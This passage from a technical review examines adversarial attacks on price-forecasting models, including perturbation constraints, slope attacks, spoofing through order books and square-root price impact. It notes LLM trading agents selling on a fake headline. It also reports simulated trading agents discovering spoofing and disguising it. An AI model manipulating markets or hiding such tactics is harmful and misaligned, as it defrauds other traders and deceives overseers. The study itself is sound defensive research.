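| 10% | 0.032% | 0.78 |
| 20% | 0.064% | 0.39 |
| 40% | 0.128% | 0.20 |
| 80% | 0.255% | 0.10 |

These are averages over the trading day. Prices usually move more just after the market opens and just before it closes, so the same perturbation can be easier to notice at midday than in the first few minutes.

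Spread evenly over 241 days, the cap of ε = 0.016 in the study by Dang-Nhu and colleagues allows a change of 0.10% in each daily price, four times the 0.025% change in the one-minute attack. But daily prices move much more than one-minute prices. At an annual volatility of 20%, 0.10% is about 0.08 daily standard deviations, while 0.025% is 0.4 one-minute standard deviations. The one-minute change was therefore about five times larger relative to normal price movements.

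Volatility also helps explain why a coordinated pattern has more effect than noise. The models in the one-minute study used returns between averages of five consecutive prices. If a pattern lowers all the prices in one five-minute block by 0.025% and raises all those in the next by the same amount, the return between the blocks changes by 0.05%. Independent random changes of 0.025% largely cancel within each block and typically shift the return by only 0.016%. For a stock with 20% annual volatility, the standard deviation of this return is about 0.12%, so the coordinated change is about 0.4 standard deviations, compared with 0.13 for the random one.

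### From a share of the price to ticks

Prices also move in fixed steps called ticks. With a tick of one cent, the 3.6-cent change on a $141 stock rounds to four cents, which barely alters the attack.

Rounding matters much more for cheaper stocks. A change of 0.025% is 50 cents at $2,000, one cent at $40 and half a cent at $20. If a feed carries only whole cents, an attacker would have to leave the $20 price alone or move it by a full cent, which is 0.05% of the price and exceeds the cap. Nehemya and colleagues recommend studying stocks below $100, but their percentage cap would leave very few possible changes for the cheapest of these.

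### Comparison with another copy of the feed

The 3.6-cent change is small relative to the price and moderate relative to volatility, but obvious when compared with an exact copy of the genuine feed. In practice, a second feed from another broker would be a less exact copy because brokers' clocks differ.

For the $141 stock with 20% annual volatility, a one-second difference between the two feeds' clocks would typically cause a mismatch of just over one cent in the closing price. A ten-second difference would typically cause a mismatch of 3.7 cents, about the same size as the attack. The usefulness of a second feed therefore depends heavily on how closely the clocks agree.

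### The turbulent week of February 2018

The patterns generally became less effective as the test data moved further from the three January days used to compute them. The exception was the week of 2 to 8 February 2018, when the market fell sharply several times and fooling rates were lower than in any other week, including the one after it.

Nehemya and colleagues suggest that the falling market made it harder to produce a false prediction of a rise. The test contained equal numbers of rises and falls over the next five minutes, but the preceding 25 minutes of data often included part of the decline, so a pattern computed in a normal market had to overcome it.

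The fixed cap may also have contributed. If annual volatility had risen from 20% to 60%, a 0.025% change would have shrunk from 0.39 to 0.13 one-minute standard deviations. Keeping the original ratio would have required a 0.075% change, or about 10.6 cents on a $141 stock. These volatility figures are illustrative, but any large increase would have the same effect.

The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because it tested only patterns that targeted a rise. If patterns that targeted a fall had also become less effective, the direction of the market could not have been the whole explanation.

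Like a fixed dollar cap, a cap fixed as a share of the price is therefore too loose in quiet markets and tighter than necessary in turbulent ones. A cap proportional to the variance, such as the one Zhang and colleagues used for general time-series models, changes too much with volatility, becoming nine times as large when volatility triples.

The defences in the one-minute study had limited success. The detectors missed altered data or raised many false alarms, and retraining the models on altered data reduced their accuracy.

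### Later work on newer models

Later research has applied similar caps to larger forecasting models, but with different data and methods. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models for Time Series Forecasting* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) tested models that included GPT-4 and TimeGPT, a large model trained on time series. One of its five datasets contained daily exchange rates for eight countries from 1990 to 2016. The models received 96 days of data and forecast the next 48.

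The attacker in this study can only submit inputs and observe the forecasts. The attack adds a small random signal to the input, measures how the forecast changes, and uses the result to estimate which direction to change the input to bring the forecast closer to random noise. It doesn't require the model's weights or future exchange rates.

The researchers set the perturbation at 2% of each dataset's mean, which they considered subtle enough to evade detection, although they did not test it against a detector. *Targeted Manipulation* also uses 2%, but of a stock's median price. A 2% change is 80 times the relative size of the one-minute perturbations. If an exchange rate has an annual volatility of 10%, its daily volatility is about 0.63%, so a 2% change is more than three daily standard deviations. Using one mean for several currencies would also cause the same problem as with the $20 and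 $2,000 stocks, since the same absolute change would be a much larger share of a low exchange rate than of a high one.

The table shows how much the average absolute forecasting error on the exchange-rate data increased under noise and under the attack.

| Model | Increase with random noise | Increase with the attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 20% | 31% |
| TimeGPT | 12% | 51% |
| TimesNet | 6% | 5% |

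The attack did clearly more damage than noise to TimeGPT, but the difference was smaller for GPT-4. It did no more damage than noise to TimesNet, a conventional network trained on the exchange-rate data. The perturbation was large enough that noise alone caused substantial errors in the two larger models, so the total damage overstates how much the attack's design contributed.

Wang and Saxena (2026) report in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* that studies of attacks on trading agents built from large language models most often target the information the agents receive, such as news. In their experiment, three language models each sold an entire position after a single fake headline. A cap on price changes does not limit such an attack.

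Forecasting models trained on price records have also grown. *Kronos* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a general model trained on more than 12 billion price records from 45 exchanges. Its main results are on the accuracy of the model's forecasts and the realism of its synthetic data. Nehemya and colleagues tested transfer between three small networks with the same inputs and training data, so their results are weak evidence of how a fixed pattern would affect a model of this kind.

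## Limits on the shape of the altered series

A cap on the size of a perturbation does not limit its shape. If an attacker can change each of eleven successive prices of a $100 stock by up to ten cents, the changes could form a sawtooth that alternates between +10 and −10 cents, a step that lowers the first five prices by ten cents and raises the other six by the same amount, or a drift that climbs from −10 to +10 cents, two cents at a time.

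| Pattern | Largest change | Root of summed squares | Sum of jumps between neighbouring changes | Average squared bend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sawtooth | 10 | 33.2 | 200 | 1,600 |
| Step | 10 | 33.2 | 20 | 89 |
| Drift | 10 | 21.0 | 20 | 0 |

The figures are in cents, except in the last column, where they are in squared cents. The bend at a point is the previous value plus the next value, minus twice the current value, which is zero on a straight line.

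All three patterns meet a ten-cent cap, and the sawtooth and the step are the same size by either measure. But the sawtooth shifts every return by about 0.20%, while the drift shifts each by only 0.02%. For one-minute returns on a stock with 20% annual volatility, these shifts are about 3 and 0.3 standard deviations.

Attacks that use only the sign of the gradient tend to produce sawtooth patterns. FGSM moves every price by the full ε, so the difference between two neighbouring prices either stays the same or changes by 2ε. If a model compares neighbouring prices, the gradients with respect to those prices often have opposite signs, so FGSM moves the prices in opposite directions. The iterated version usually produces a similar pattern, because it clips any change that exceeds ε back to +ε or −ε.

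### A penalty for rough perturbations

Pialla, Ismail Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Time series adversarial attacks*, added a smoothness penalty to the attacker's objective. Their attack looks for the perturbation r that minimises

−μ · KL(f(x), f(x + r)) + α · ‖r‖₂ + λ · Σ |rᵢ − rᵢ₊₁|

Here f gives the model's probability for each class, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the attack changes those probabilities. The second term penalises the size of the changes to the series, and the third penalises jumps between neighbouring changes, as in the fourth column of the table. The weights μ, α and λ set the balance between the terms.

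The penalty is the same for the step and the drift because it measures total movement, not how suddenly the movement happens. The researchers' separate smoothness measure, the average squared bend, does distinguish them. An isolated jump might look odd in a temperature record, but prices often jump, so this weakness matters less for price data.

Genuine prices are also rough. If returns are independent with volatility σ, the average squared second difference of the price series is about 2σ². A sawtooth perturbation that alternates between +a and −a adds 16a², so it nearly doubles the roughness when a = σ/3. The penalty applies only to the perturbation, so a smooth perturbation preserves the natural roughness of the prices.

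Pialla and colleagues tested the attack on InceptionTime, a neural network that classifies time series, using the 128 datasets of the public UCR archive. They did not test it on market prices. The smooth attack fooled the classifier about as often as iterated FGSM, and its perturbations were smaller on most datasets. Without the smoothness penalty, the attack succeeded more often on almost every dataset. In a closer test on two datasets, success fell as λ increased.

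In one example that every attack had altered successfully, the smooth perturbation was the largest, measured by the square root of the summed squared changes, yet the researchers judged it the only one invisible to the eye. However, after they retrained the classifier on smoothly altered examples, the smooth attack failed on every test series in 72 of the 128 datasets.

Smoothness still has no standard measure. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026), a paper on images, proposes blurring a perturbation to different degrees and measuring how much it changes. A sawtooth perturbation would score badly because averaging neighbouring values almost removes it.

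### Similarity to the original series

Shen and Li (2025) used cosine similarity to preserve the shape of a series. For an original series x and an altered series x′, it is

cos(x, x′) = Σ xᵢx′ᵢ / (‖x‖ · ‖x′‖)

The similarity score is 1 if one series is an exact positive multiple of the other, and it falls as they become less proportional. The attack in *Targeted Manipulation* modifies iterated FGSM by comparing the altered series with a copy of the original in which every price is higher by ε. If the altered series is less similar to the original than this copy is, the attack uses the copy instead. It then makes the same comparison with a copy in which every price is lower by ε.

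This rule is very strict for prices. Suppose a stock trades around $100, its prices have a standard deviation of $5 over the window, and ε is $2. Adding $2 to every price hardly changes their proportions. To remain as similar to the original, a sawtooth would have to be less than about ten cents high, and a gradual drift would have to be nearly as small. Almost any pattern other than a uniform shift would fail, even a smooth one.

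*Targeted Manipulation* tested the method on S&P 500 stocks, with changes capped at 2% of the median price. The method raised the average absolute forecasting error from 2.15 to 2.57, while iterated FGSM raised it to 3.38 under the same cap. The similarity rule therefore removed about two-thirds of the additional error. The average slope of the forecasts barely changed, as would happen if the attack had mostly added a constant to every price. Such a shift preserves the price changes within the window but creates a 2% jump where the altered data begin.

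### Matching statistical features

Belkhouja and Doppa (2022), in *Adversarial Framework with Certified Robustness for Time-Series Domain via Statistical Features*, replaced the cap on individual changes with limits on summary statistics:

|Sᵢ(x′) − Sᵢ(x)| ≤ εᵢ for every feature Sᵢ

The features were the mean, standard deviation, root mean square and either skewness or kurtosis. Skewness measures how lopsided the values are, and is the average cubed deviation from the mean divided by the cube of the standard deviation. The root mean square adds little, because the mean and standard deviation determine it.

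The researchers argue that a change within a size cap can still be large enough to turn a series into a genuine example of another class. In their chlorine concentration data, some series from different classes differed by no more than the average FGSM perturbation. This problem does not arise for price forecasts when an attacker alters the data feed, because the correct answer depends on what the real market does next.

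The attack enforces these limits indirectly, by minimising the sum of the differences in the features together with a loss that favours the target class. It also transforms the data instead of just adding a perturbation. A first-degree transformation, for example, is x′ₜ = aₜ + bₜ · xₜ, with separate coefficients for each time step. Any altered version of a single series can also be written as the original plus a perturbation, but the transformation allows more freedom when the same coefficients must work on many series, because the change can then depend on the value it alters.

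The nine datasets covered subjects such as body movements, chlorine concentrations and handwriting, but not finance. On two datasets from wearable sensors, the attack produced the target class at least 70% of the time in most settings. Attacks transferred from a convolutional network to recurrent ones succeeded 5.5% to 89% of the time.

The effect of the limits depends heavily on whether they apply to prices or returns. Suppose 100 daily prices average $100 with a standard deviation of $6, and daily volatility is 1.6%. Alternately adding $1 to one day's price and subtracting $1 from the next raises the standard deviation of the prices only to $6.08, but raises the volatility of the returns to about 2.6%.

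Matching the statistics of the returns would expose this sawtooth, but it would not restrict the order of the returns. A month of returns has the same mean, standard deviation, skewness and kurtosis in any order, although the price can follow a very different path. Belkhouja and Doppa started with nine candidate features, of which only autocorrelation, which measures how each value relates to earlier ones, depends on order. They left it out of the final set, which they chose by how well the optimisation could match each feature.

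### Distance from the class distribution

Another approach is to compare an altered series with typical examples of each class. Wang, Du and colleagues, in *TSFool* (2024), define a Camouflage Coefficient for a series x′ that belongs to class i but that the model assigns to class j:

C(x′) = (‖x′ − mᵢ‖ / dᵢ) / (‖x′ − mⱼ‖ / dⱼ)

Here mᵢ is the average of all the series in class i, and dᵢ is their average distance from mᵢ. If an altered series is 1.2 times the average distance from the centre of its own class and 1.5 times the average distance from the centre of the wrong class, C is 0.8. A value above 1 means the series now resembles the wrong class more than its own.

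To keep C low, TSFool searches for a genuine series that the model misclassifies even though it resembles the rest of its class. It then moves a similar, correctly classified series towards that one until the prediction changes. On ten UCR datasets, TSFool's average coefficient was 0.81, compared with 1.08 for FGSM. An attack that searches along the model's decision boundary made smaller changes, averaging 3.0% of the data's range instead of TSFool's 4.6%, but they were less well hidden by this measure, with a coefficient of 0.88.

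In the main comparison, TSFool chose which series to alter, which may have made its task easier. The researchers report that a version without this choice remained competitive. They tested the method on classification data, including heartbeats, not on prices.

The coefficient would probably provide little information about price forecasts. Windows that precede a rise look very similar to windows that precede a fall, which is why even good models are often wrong. The two class averages would be nearly the same, and C would be close to 1 for almost every window, whether or not an attacker had altered it.

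### Changes at only a few points

An attacker can also avoid a sawtooth by leaving most of the series alone, as Gallagher and colleagues did with their single-value attack. Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learn from Adversarial Examples*, limit both the number of altered points and the size of each change:

x′ₜ = xₜ + δ · pₜ at the chosen points, and x′ₜ = xₜ elsewhere
ε = β · average range between the highest and lowest values

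Here pₜ is the change at a chosen point, and δ scales it. A cap based on the range can be loose for prices. Over a window of 100 independent daily returns, the range of the price is typically about 15 times the daily volatility, so β = 0.2 would permit a change of about three times the daily volatility.

The researchers first used an existing attack, nVITA, which repeatedly queries the model to find the most damaging point to change. They then trained a small network on 100 of the resulting examples to predict which point to change and by how much. The trained network needed no further queries to the model.

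Two of the four datasets were financial: the exchange rate between the US dollar and the Chinese yuan, and an exchange-traded note that follows the price of crude oil. The table gives the forecasting error of the convolutional models at β = 0.2, with one altered point per window for both sparse attacks. An error of 1 means the model does no better than always predicting the average.

| Dataset | No attack | One point, by search | One point, by trained network | FGSM |
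|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar–yuan rate | 0.081 | 0.085 | 0.083 | 0.132 |
| Oil note | 0.064 | 0.066 | 0.064 | 0.096 |
| Electricity use | 0.591 | 0.917 | 0.705 | 1.298 |

Changing one point by search added nearly half as much error as FGSM on electricity use data, but less than a tenth as much on the two financial series.

The trained network did not learn the attack well on financial data. It selected the same point as the search in at most 20% of cases. On the exchange rate, it also did more damage to the convolutional model under a cap of β = 0.05 (error 0.095) than under β = 0.2 (error 0.083). A larger cap should not make an attack weaker, so chance or poor training probably explains part of the result.

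Researchers disagree about whether sparse changes are harder to see. Xiao and colleagues consider changes to a whole series more conspicuous, and point to the sawtooth pattern that FGSM leaves. Pialla and colleagues argue that a single altered point has to be extreme to have enough effect, which makes it very noticeable. The results on the financial series support their argument, since a single change under a fairly loose cap had little effect.

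### Time order and overlapping windows

Of these five constraints, only the smoothness penalty depends on the order of the time steps. Rearranging the original and altered series in the same way would leave the other four unchanged.

| Constraint | What it limits | Depends on time order | Financial data tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothness penalty | Jumps between neighbouring changes | Yes | None |
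| Cosine similarity | Departure from a scaled copy | No | S&P 500 stocks |
| Statistical features | Change in summary statistics | No | None |
| Camouflage Coefficient | Relative distance from the true class | No | None |
| Few altered points | Number of changes | No | Dollar–yuan rate, oil note |

Even a smooth perturbation can be inconsistent between overlapping windows, as in Gallagher and colleagues' experiment. *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) criticizes existing attacks on forecasting models for this inconsistency, including attacks with similarity constraints.

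### Attacks on the slope of a forecast

*Targeted Manipulation* introduces two attacks that control the shape of the forecast instead of the shape of the altered prices. The paper is an undergraduate research project by Dominik Luszczynski and tests one victim model with full access to its gradients.

Luszczynski used adjusted daily prices of S&P 500 stocks from May 2015 to May 2025, with 360 stocks for training, 48 for validation and 72 for testing. He trained N-HiTS, a forecasting network that samples a series at several rates and adds up forecasts of its slower and faster movements. It used 100 days of data to predict the next 20. Its inputs included the price, log returns, moving averages, rolling standard deviations and the day of the week. He averaged successive forecasts that covered the same day. The averaged forecasts followed a stock's general trend but missed its small fluctuations.

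Earlier targeted attacks could push a forecast up or down, but Luszczynski argues that this is of little use to an attacker if the trend stays the same. The General Slope Attack therefore targets the slope between the first and last points of the forecast:

m = (last forecast − first forecast) / number of days between them

The Least-Squares Slope Attack targets the slope of the line that best fits the whole forecast:

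m = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(x − x̄)²

where x is the day, y is the forecast price, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages. Both attacks minimise the same loss:

loss = c · e^(−t·d·m) to make the slope rise (t = 1) or fall (t = −1)
loss = c · m² to make it flat (t = 0)

The constants c and d are positive. With t = 1, the loss shrinks as the slope increases. Neither formula includes the actual future price, so the attacker does not need to know it.

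Luszczynski attacked the first 300 days of each test stock, which gave about 200 days of forecasts. The table shows the average slope, in price per day, that each upward attack achieved on its own measure. The cap is a fraction of each stock's median price.

| Cap | Slope between endpoints (General Slope Attack) | Slope of best-fitting line (Least-Squares Slope Attack) |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.0337 | 0.0222 |
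| 0.5% | 0.0437 | 0.0297 |
| 2% | 0.0676 | 0.0496 |
| 4% | 0.0893 | 0.0722 |

A cap of 0.5% increased the slopes by about 30% and 34%, and a cap of 2% roughly doubled them. Loosening the cap further added gradually less, with no clear threshold. For the General Slope Attack, the first half a percentage point added 0.0100 to the slope, the step from 1.5% to 2% added 0.0070, and the last step, from 3.5% to 4%, added 0.0047. The Least-Squares Slope Attack gained 0.0075, 0.0063 and 0.0055 from the same steps, so its gains shrank more slowly. These figures are averages of slopes in price units, which gives expensive stocks more weight.

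The slope attacks had little effect on forecasting error. At 2%, the upward General Slope Attack raised the average absolute error from 2.15 to 2.26, although it doubled the slope. Iterated FGSM raised the error to 3.38 and left the slope nearly unchanged. A trader who monitored only the average error could therefore miss the slope attack.

At the same cap, the downward General Slope Attack brought the average slope almost exactly to zero, while the version meant to produce a flat forecast only reduced it to 0.0180. The cap may have been too small to flatten the steepest forecasts. On the other stocks, the flat version stopped near zero, while the downward version pushed their slopes below zero, which offset the steep ones in the average. Luszczynski suggests instead that the squared penalty was too weak, but this is less likely because the attack uses only the sign of the gradient, so a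 stronger penalty would not change the steps.

Because the attack alters one continuous price series, overlapping windows remain consistent with each other. But it optimises all 300 days together, so it needs later prices to choose changes to earlier ones.

### What a 2% cap allows

Because the cap applies to prices, opposite shifts of 2% on neighbouring days can change the return between them by about 4 percentage points. That change is about 2.5 standard deviations at the daily volatility of 1.63% in Luszczynski's sample of one stock. If the attack alternated in this way throughout the series, measured volatility would rise to about 4.3%.

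A drift from −2% to +2% over 100 days would shift each return by 0.04%, or 0.025 standard deviations. The same cap therefore allows both an obvious sawtooth and a nearly invisible drift. Luszczynski does not report the returns of the altered series, so it is unclear where his attacks fall between the two, although the detector trained on them did little better than chance.

Smaller caps on price changes reduce the distortion of returns but do not remove it. Shifting two consecutive prices by the full cap in opposite directions changes the return between them by 0.6 standard deviations when the cap is 0.5%, and by 4.9 when it is 4%. Each stock's cap is also a fixed dollar amount, so it allows larger percentage changes as the price falls below the median.

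### Generating a whole series

Luszczynski also replaced the fixed cap with a generative adversarial network. This consists of a generator, which produces synthetic data from random noise, and a critic, which learns to tell them from genuine data. As the critic improves, the generator has to produce more realistic data to satisfy it. To turn this into an attack, he added the N-HiTS model as a second critic, so the generator minimised

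realism loss + α · least-squares slope loss of the N-HiTS forecast

The generator received noise and 99 days of one stock's real log returns, and learned to produce similar returns. Luszczynski converted these into prices before passing them to N-HiTS. He trained the generator in five rounds, gradually raising α from 0.25 to 0.35. Larger increases made the data unrealistic.

The table compares 2,000 genuine and 2,000 generated series.

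| Statistic of daily log returns | Genuine | Generated |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.057% | −0.099% |
| Standard deviation | 1.63% | 1.48% |
| Interquartile range | 1.82% | 1.72% |
| Skewness | −0.38 | −0.43 |
| Kurtosis | 5.74 | 4.31 |

Most of the statistics are close, although the generated returns had lower kurtosis and so fewer extremes. The mean changed sign, but the difference of 0.16 percentage points a day is only about one standard error for a 99-day window, so it would be hard to detect in a single series. The difference accumulates, however, and at these averages the genuine price would end the window about 6% above its starting point and the generated price about 9% below it, a much larger gap than a 2% cap would allow.

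The generated prices fell on average, but the forecasts rose, with the slope of the best-fitting line going from −0.002 to 0.217. The generator kept producing one pattern, a large initial rise followed by a steep drop, after which N-HiTS predicted a recovery. Luszczynski identifies this as mode collapse, a common failure in which a generator produces nearly the same output every time. The returns in each series had plausible statistics, but the repeated pattern made the generated data easy for a trained detector to recognise.

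## Attacks that must place real orders

In the experiments described so far, researchers altered the price data directly. An attacker who trades in the market has to alter it by placing orders on an exchange where other people are also trading.

### The order book

A limit order is an offer to buy shares at or below a stated price, or to sell them at or above one. The exchange lists the waiting limit orders in its order book. This is a small invented book:

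| Buy price | Shares wanted | Sell price | Shares offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10.00 | 300 | $10.01 | 200 |
| $9.99 | 500 | $10.02 | 400 |
| $9.98 | 200 | $10.03 | 400 |

The best buyer offers $10.00 and the best seller asks $10.01, so nothing trades yet. Someone who wants 300 shares immediately must buy 200 at $10.01 and 100 at $10.02. That purchase raises the best sell price to $10.02 and the midpoint between the best buy and sell prices from $10.005 to $10.01.

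An attacker can also change the book without trading. The average of all six prices, weighted by the number of shares at each, is $10.0065. If the attacker offers to buy 500 more shares at $9.98, the best prices stay the same, but this average falls to $10.0012 because the extra demand gives more weight to a low price.

An attacker who controls the data feed could write $10.0012 directly into the data, but a trader who places a real order must order a whole number of shares and have $4,990 of capital. If sellers fill the 1,000 shares ahead of the new order, the trader starts buying in a falling market. Other traders may also respond to the apparent demand by raising their own bids, which changes the average again.

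The exchange also keeps a record of orders. *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?* (Sato and Kanazawa, 2024) studies price movements using Tokyo Stock Exchange data that trace every order from submission to its end and identify the server that sent it. In the United States, brokers report orders to a central database, the Consolidated Audit Trail. Brokers' own monitoring is less reliable. FINRA, which regulates brokers, found that some firms' systems could not detect spoofing and similar schemes, according to *FINRA Issues 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), a summary by the law firm Sidley.

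### Spoofing

The US Dodd-Frank Act defines spoofing as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". The CFTC, the futures regulator, explains how it applies this provision in *Antidisruptive Practices Authority* (2013). The provision covers futures and swaps venues. For shares such as Ford's, authorities rely on the Securities Exchange Act and FINRA's rules. *Spoofing US Law and Enforcement*, a law firm's guide, lists both among the provisions used against spoofing.

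Traders legally cancel genuine orders all the time as prices change, so whether an order is illegal spoofing depends on what the trader intended when placing it. Recklessness is not enough. Order data can show a suspicious pattern, but investigators still have to establish intent.

Automated traders can learn to spoof without being told to. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025) describes simulations in which a trading agent rewarded only for profit discovered the tactic, and others in which a model learned to disguise it as legitimate trading.

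### Simulated orders in three stocks

Goldblum and colleagues tested order-based attacks on Nasdaq data for Ford, General Electric and Nvidia from September and October 2019. They used the first hour of each trading day, when volume was highest, training on 16 days and testing on four. The input was a size-weighted average, as in the example above, but of twenty prices. For each stock, they trained a linear model, a plain neural network with four hidden layers and a recurrent network.

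The simulated attacker could add whole shares only at these twenty prices, so the average always stayed between the lowest and highest prices in the book.

An order stays in the book until someone fills or cancels it, so the simulation carries each of the attacker's orders forward into every later snapshot that includes its price. When any trade occurs at that price, the simulation treats the attacker's whole order as filled and removes it. The calculation is differentiable, so the attacker can compute how a small change to an early order would affect the model's prediction at the end of the minute.

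However, the simulation replays past data, so the other traders do not react to the attacker. *Learning Not to Spoof* (2023) used a simulated market in which traders could react, with 1,000 ordinary traders and ten fast ones that read the order book. Across 1,160 simulated market days, the fast trader closest to the exchange suffered least from the spoofing. Speed may therefore offer some protection, which replaying past data cannot show.

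### Three measures of size

Goldblum and colleagues measured an attack's size in three ways. Cost is the change in the value of the attacker's cash and shares over the minute, excluding fees. Capital required is the total value of all the orders if every one were filled. Relative size is the attacker's shares in the book as a percentage of all the shares there.

In the small book above, the 500-share order requires $4,990 of capital and has a relative size of 25%. It costs nothing if nobody fills it, and $5 if someone does and the price ends at $9.97.

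The average cost was below $1 for every stock and model, because few orders were filled and prices rose about as often as they fell. The real cost is probably higher, since a waiting buy order tends to be filled when the price is falling, and other traders might have moved against the attacker. Instead of capping the cost, the researchers capped the attacker's capital at $100,000 per attack.

### Accuracy losses and the 33% baseline

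The main attack optimised the orders step by step until the model gave a wrong answer or the attacker reached the capital limit. For comparison, the researchers placed random orders with a budget of more than $2 million. The table shows the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, and the average capital used in successful optimised attacks.

| Stock and model | Accuracy without attack | Random orders | Optimised orders | Capital |
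|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford, linear | 34.66% | −0.27 | −18.00 | $26,808 |
| Ford, plain network | 36.56% | −3.44 | −29.34 | $24,055 |
| Ford, recurrent | 36.40% | −0.86 | −14.64 | $10,340 |
| General Electric, linear | 36.41% | −1.38 | −16.88 | $34,513 |
| General Electric, plain network | 36.87% | −3.22 | −27.00 | $23,853 |
| General Electric, recurrent | 35.65% | −2.64 | −15.06 | $12,580 |
| Nvidia, linear | 34.15% | +3.32 | −5.17 | $53,805 |
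| Nvidia, plain network | 35.69% | −1.30 | −8.09 | $49,556 |
| Nvidia, recurrent | 37.11% | −1.23 | −1.55 | $5,327 |

The attack on Ford's plain network reversed four in five of its correct predictions, reducing its accuracy to about 7%. The successful attacks increased the number of shares in the order book by an average of only 0.4%.

But even before the attack, these models were barely more accurate than guessing, which is right 33.3% of the time. Accuracy can fall far below that only because the attacker knows the right answer and steers the model away from it. Even a model with no forecasting skill could lose 30 percentage points this way. The loss therefore shows how sensitive a model is to chosen orders, but it is a poor measure of how much useful forecasting the attack destroyed.

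Random orders also look more harmful when compared with this baseline, because noise that made a model's answers completely random would lower its accuracy only to about 33%. The plain network for Ford had an advantage of 3.2 points over guessing and lost 3.4 points to random orders. The plain network for General Electric lost 3.2 of its 3.5 points. Random orders thus removed nearly all of the two models' advantage over guessing, although they needed about 80 times as much capital as the optimised attacks.

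The recurrent networks seemed more resistant, but the researchers suspect gradient masking, where a model's gradients are a poor guide for an attacker even though other attacks still work. Their later results support this, because patterns computed on other models fooled the recurrent network most often.

### Why Nvidia resisted

An Nvidia share cost about $180 at the time and a Ford share about $9, and Nvidia had roughly one-fifth of Ford's trading volume. The attacker could therefore change Nvidia's average only in coarse steps.

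A one-minute window contains 6,000 snapshots with twenty prices each, or 120,000 places where an attack could add shares. The $100,000 limit allows about 11,000 Ford shares but only about 560 Nvidia shares. An optimised pattern that calls for a fraction of a share in many places loses most of its detail when rounded to whole shares. Successful attacks on Nvidia's linear model and plain network also had relative sizes of about 2.5%, about six times those for Ford.

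The protection comes from the share price and the volume, not from a more robust model. A stock split would weaken it by making each share cheaper. Zeng and colleagues repeat the finding in their 2026 survey without a new experiment.

### A fixed pattern of orders

Goldblum and colleagues also computed universal patterns of orders, which specify how many shares to add at each moment and how far from the best price to place them. The table gives the fooling rates of two such patterns on Ford data.

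| Pattern computed on | Linear model | Plain network | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 9.5% | 23.75% | 31.21% |
| Plain network | 11.90% | 36.10% | 40.46% |

The researchers then measured how much less effective the attack would be with smaller orders. Without a limit on size, a pattern computed on Ford's plain network had a relative size of 3.8% and fooled the target model on 157 of 341 inputs (46%). With a penalty on relative size, the pattern shrank to 0.9% and fooled the model on 123 inputs (36%). The penalty therefore reduced the pattern's size by 76% and the number of successes by 22%.

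This trade-off favours the attacker, but a single comparison is not enough to determine where further reductions would make the attack fail. The 341 inputs also leave out the nearly two-thirds of the test data that Ford's plain network already got wrong.

A person can recognise the patterns. To make a model forecast a fall, the attacker places sell orders, then buy orders, then more sell orders, which creates a dip in the average. The researchers explain that the models predict that prices will reverse after such an extreme. Some attacks on individual windows concentrated orders at the edges of the book, much as human spoofers do.

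### Large orders that could pay for themselves

Goldblum and colleagues measured changes in predictions, not profit. In *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks*, Fabre and Challet (2025) asked which orders could be profitable for a spoofer. They used orders for the cryptocurrencies bitcoin and ether on the exchange Coinbase.

They trained a small network, with one hidden layer of 64 units, to predict the distribution of price changes over the next second. Its inputs included each recent order's size and distance from the current price. They then imagined a trader who places a small order to sell $100 of bitcoin at the best sell price, and a large buy order, which the trader doesn't want filled, to push the price up. If the small order is still waiting after one second, the trader sells at the market price and pays a 0.05% fee. If the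 large order is filled, the trader must sell what it bought and pay the same fee.

For each real order, the researchers compared the imaginary trader's expected cost with and without the order. They labelled the order suspicious if it lowered that cost. Of 8.6 million orders of at least $4,500, about 31% were labelled suspicious.

This figure is not an estimate of how common spoofing is. Anyone with a genuine wish to buy could have placed the same order, and the data did not identify traders. It means that 31% of large orders had a size and position from which the model expected an imaginary spoofer to gain. At that rate, the method would flag about 2.7 million large orders in four days, so the researchers propose it as a first filter. (The paper dates these four days to December 2024 but describes a dataset from December 2022, so one of the years is probably a misprint.)

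The suspicious large orders averaged $25,291, compared with $15,980 for the others. They were also further from the best price, at 7.45 basis points (hundredths of a percent) instead of 4.06, which makes a spoofer's order less likely to be filled. The average suspicious order is about 250 times the size of the $100 order, so the fee for unwinding it is $12.65, while a successful spoof saves a fee of five cents. Ignoring the spread and price changes, the large order is worthwhile only if its chance of being filled is less than 1/250 of the amount by which it raises the small order's chance of being filled.

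The 31% therefore depends on very small probabilities. If bitcoin's annual volatility is 50%, its price typically moves by about 0.9 basis points in a second, so a fall of 7.45 basis points would be about eight standard deviations. The researchers fitted a skewed version of the normal distribution, which gives such moves almost no probability. Real prices have heavier tails, so the model may understate the risk and label too many orders as profitable. Assuming a $100 order lowers that number, because a spoofer with more to sell would gain more from the same large order.

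### The square-root law of price impact

Waiting orders can mislead a model that reads the order book. To mislead one that reads only traded prices, an attacker must move the price, usually by buying or selling. The resulting movement is called price impact. For a large order split into many smaller trades, it follows the square-root law on average:

price move / σ = c · √(Q / V)

σ is the stock's daily volatility, Q is the number of shares the trader buys or sells, and V is the number that normally changes hands in a day. Sato and Kanazawa tested the law on all liquid Tokyo stocks from 2012 to 2019. They estimated the exponent from the data, and it averaged 0.489 across 2,299 measurements, each for one stock in one of two periods. The average c was 0.842. When they measured 1,293 active traders separately, the exponent averaged 0.493, which suggests that the law would still hold if an attacker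 traded in a different style.

Solving the formula for volume gives the amount needed for a chosen move, Q / V = (move / (c·σ))². The table applies this to a stock with 20% annual volatility and $1 billion of daily trading. The last column assumes that the price returns to its starting point before the attacker can sell. The price rises along a square-root curve as the attacker buys, so the average share costs the starting price plus two-thirds of the final rise.

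| Price move | Share of daily volume | Purchases needed | Loss if the price returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025% | 0.06% | $0.56 million | $93 |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | $8.9 million | $5,900 |
| 0.5% | 22% | $222 million | $740,000 |
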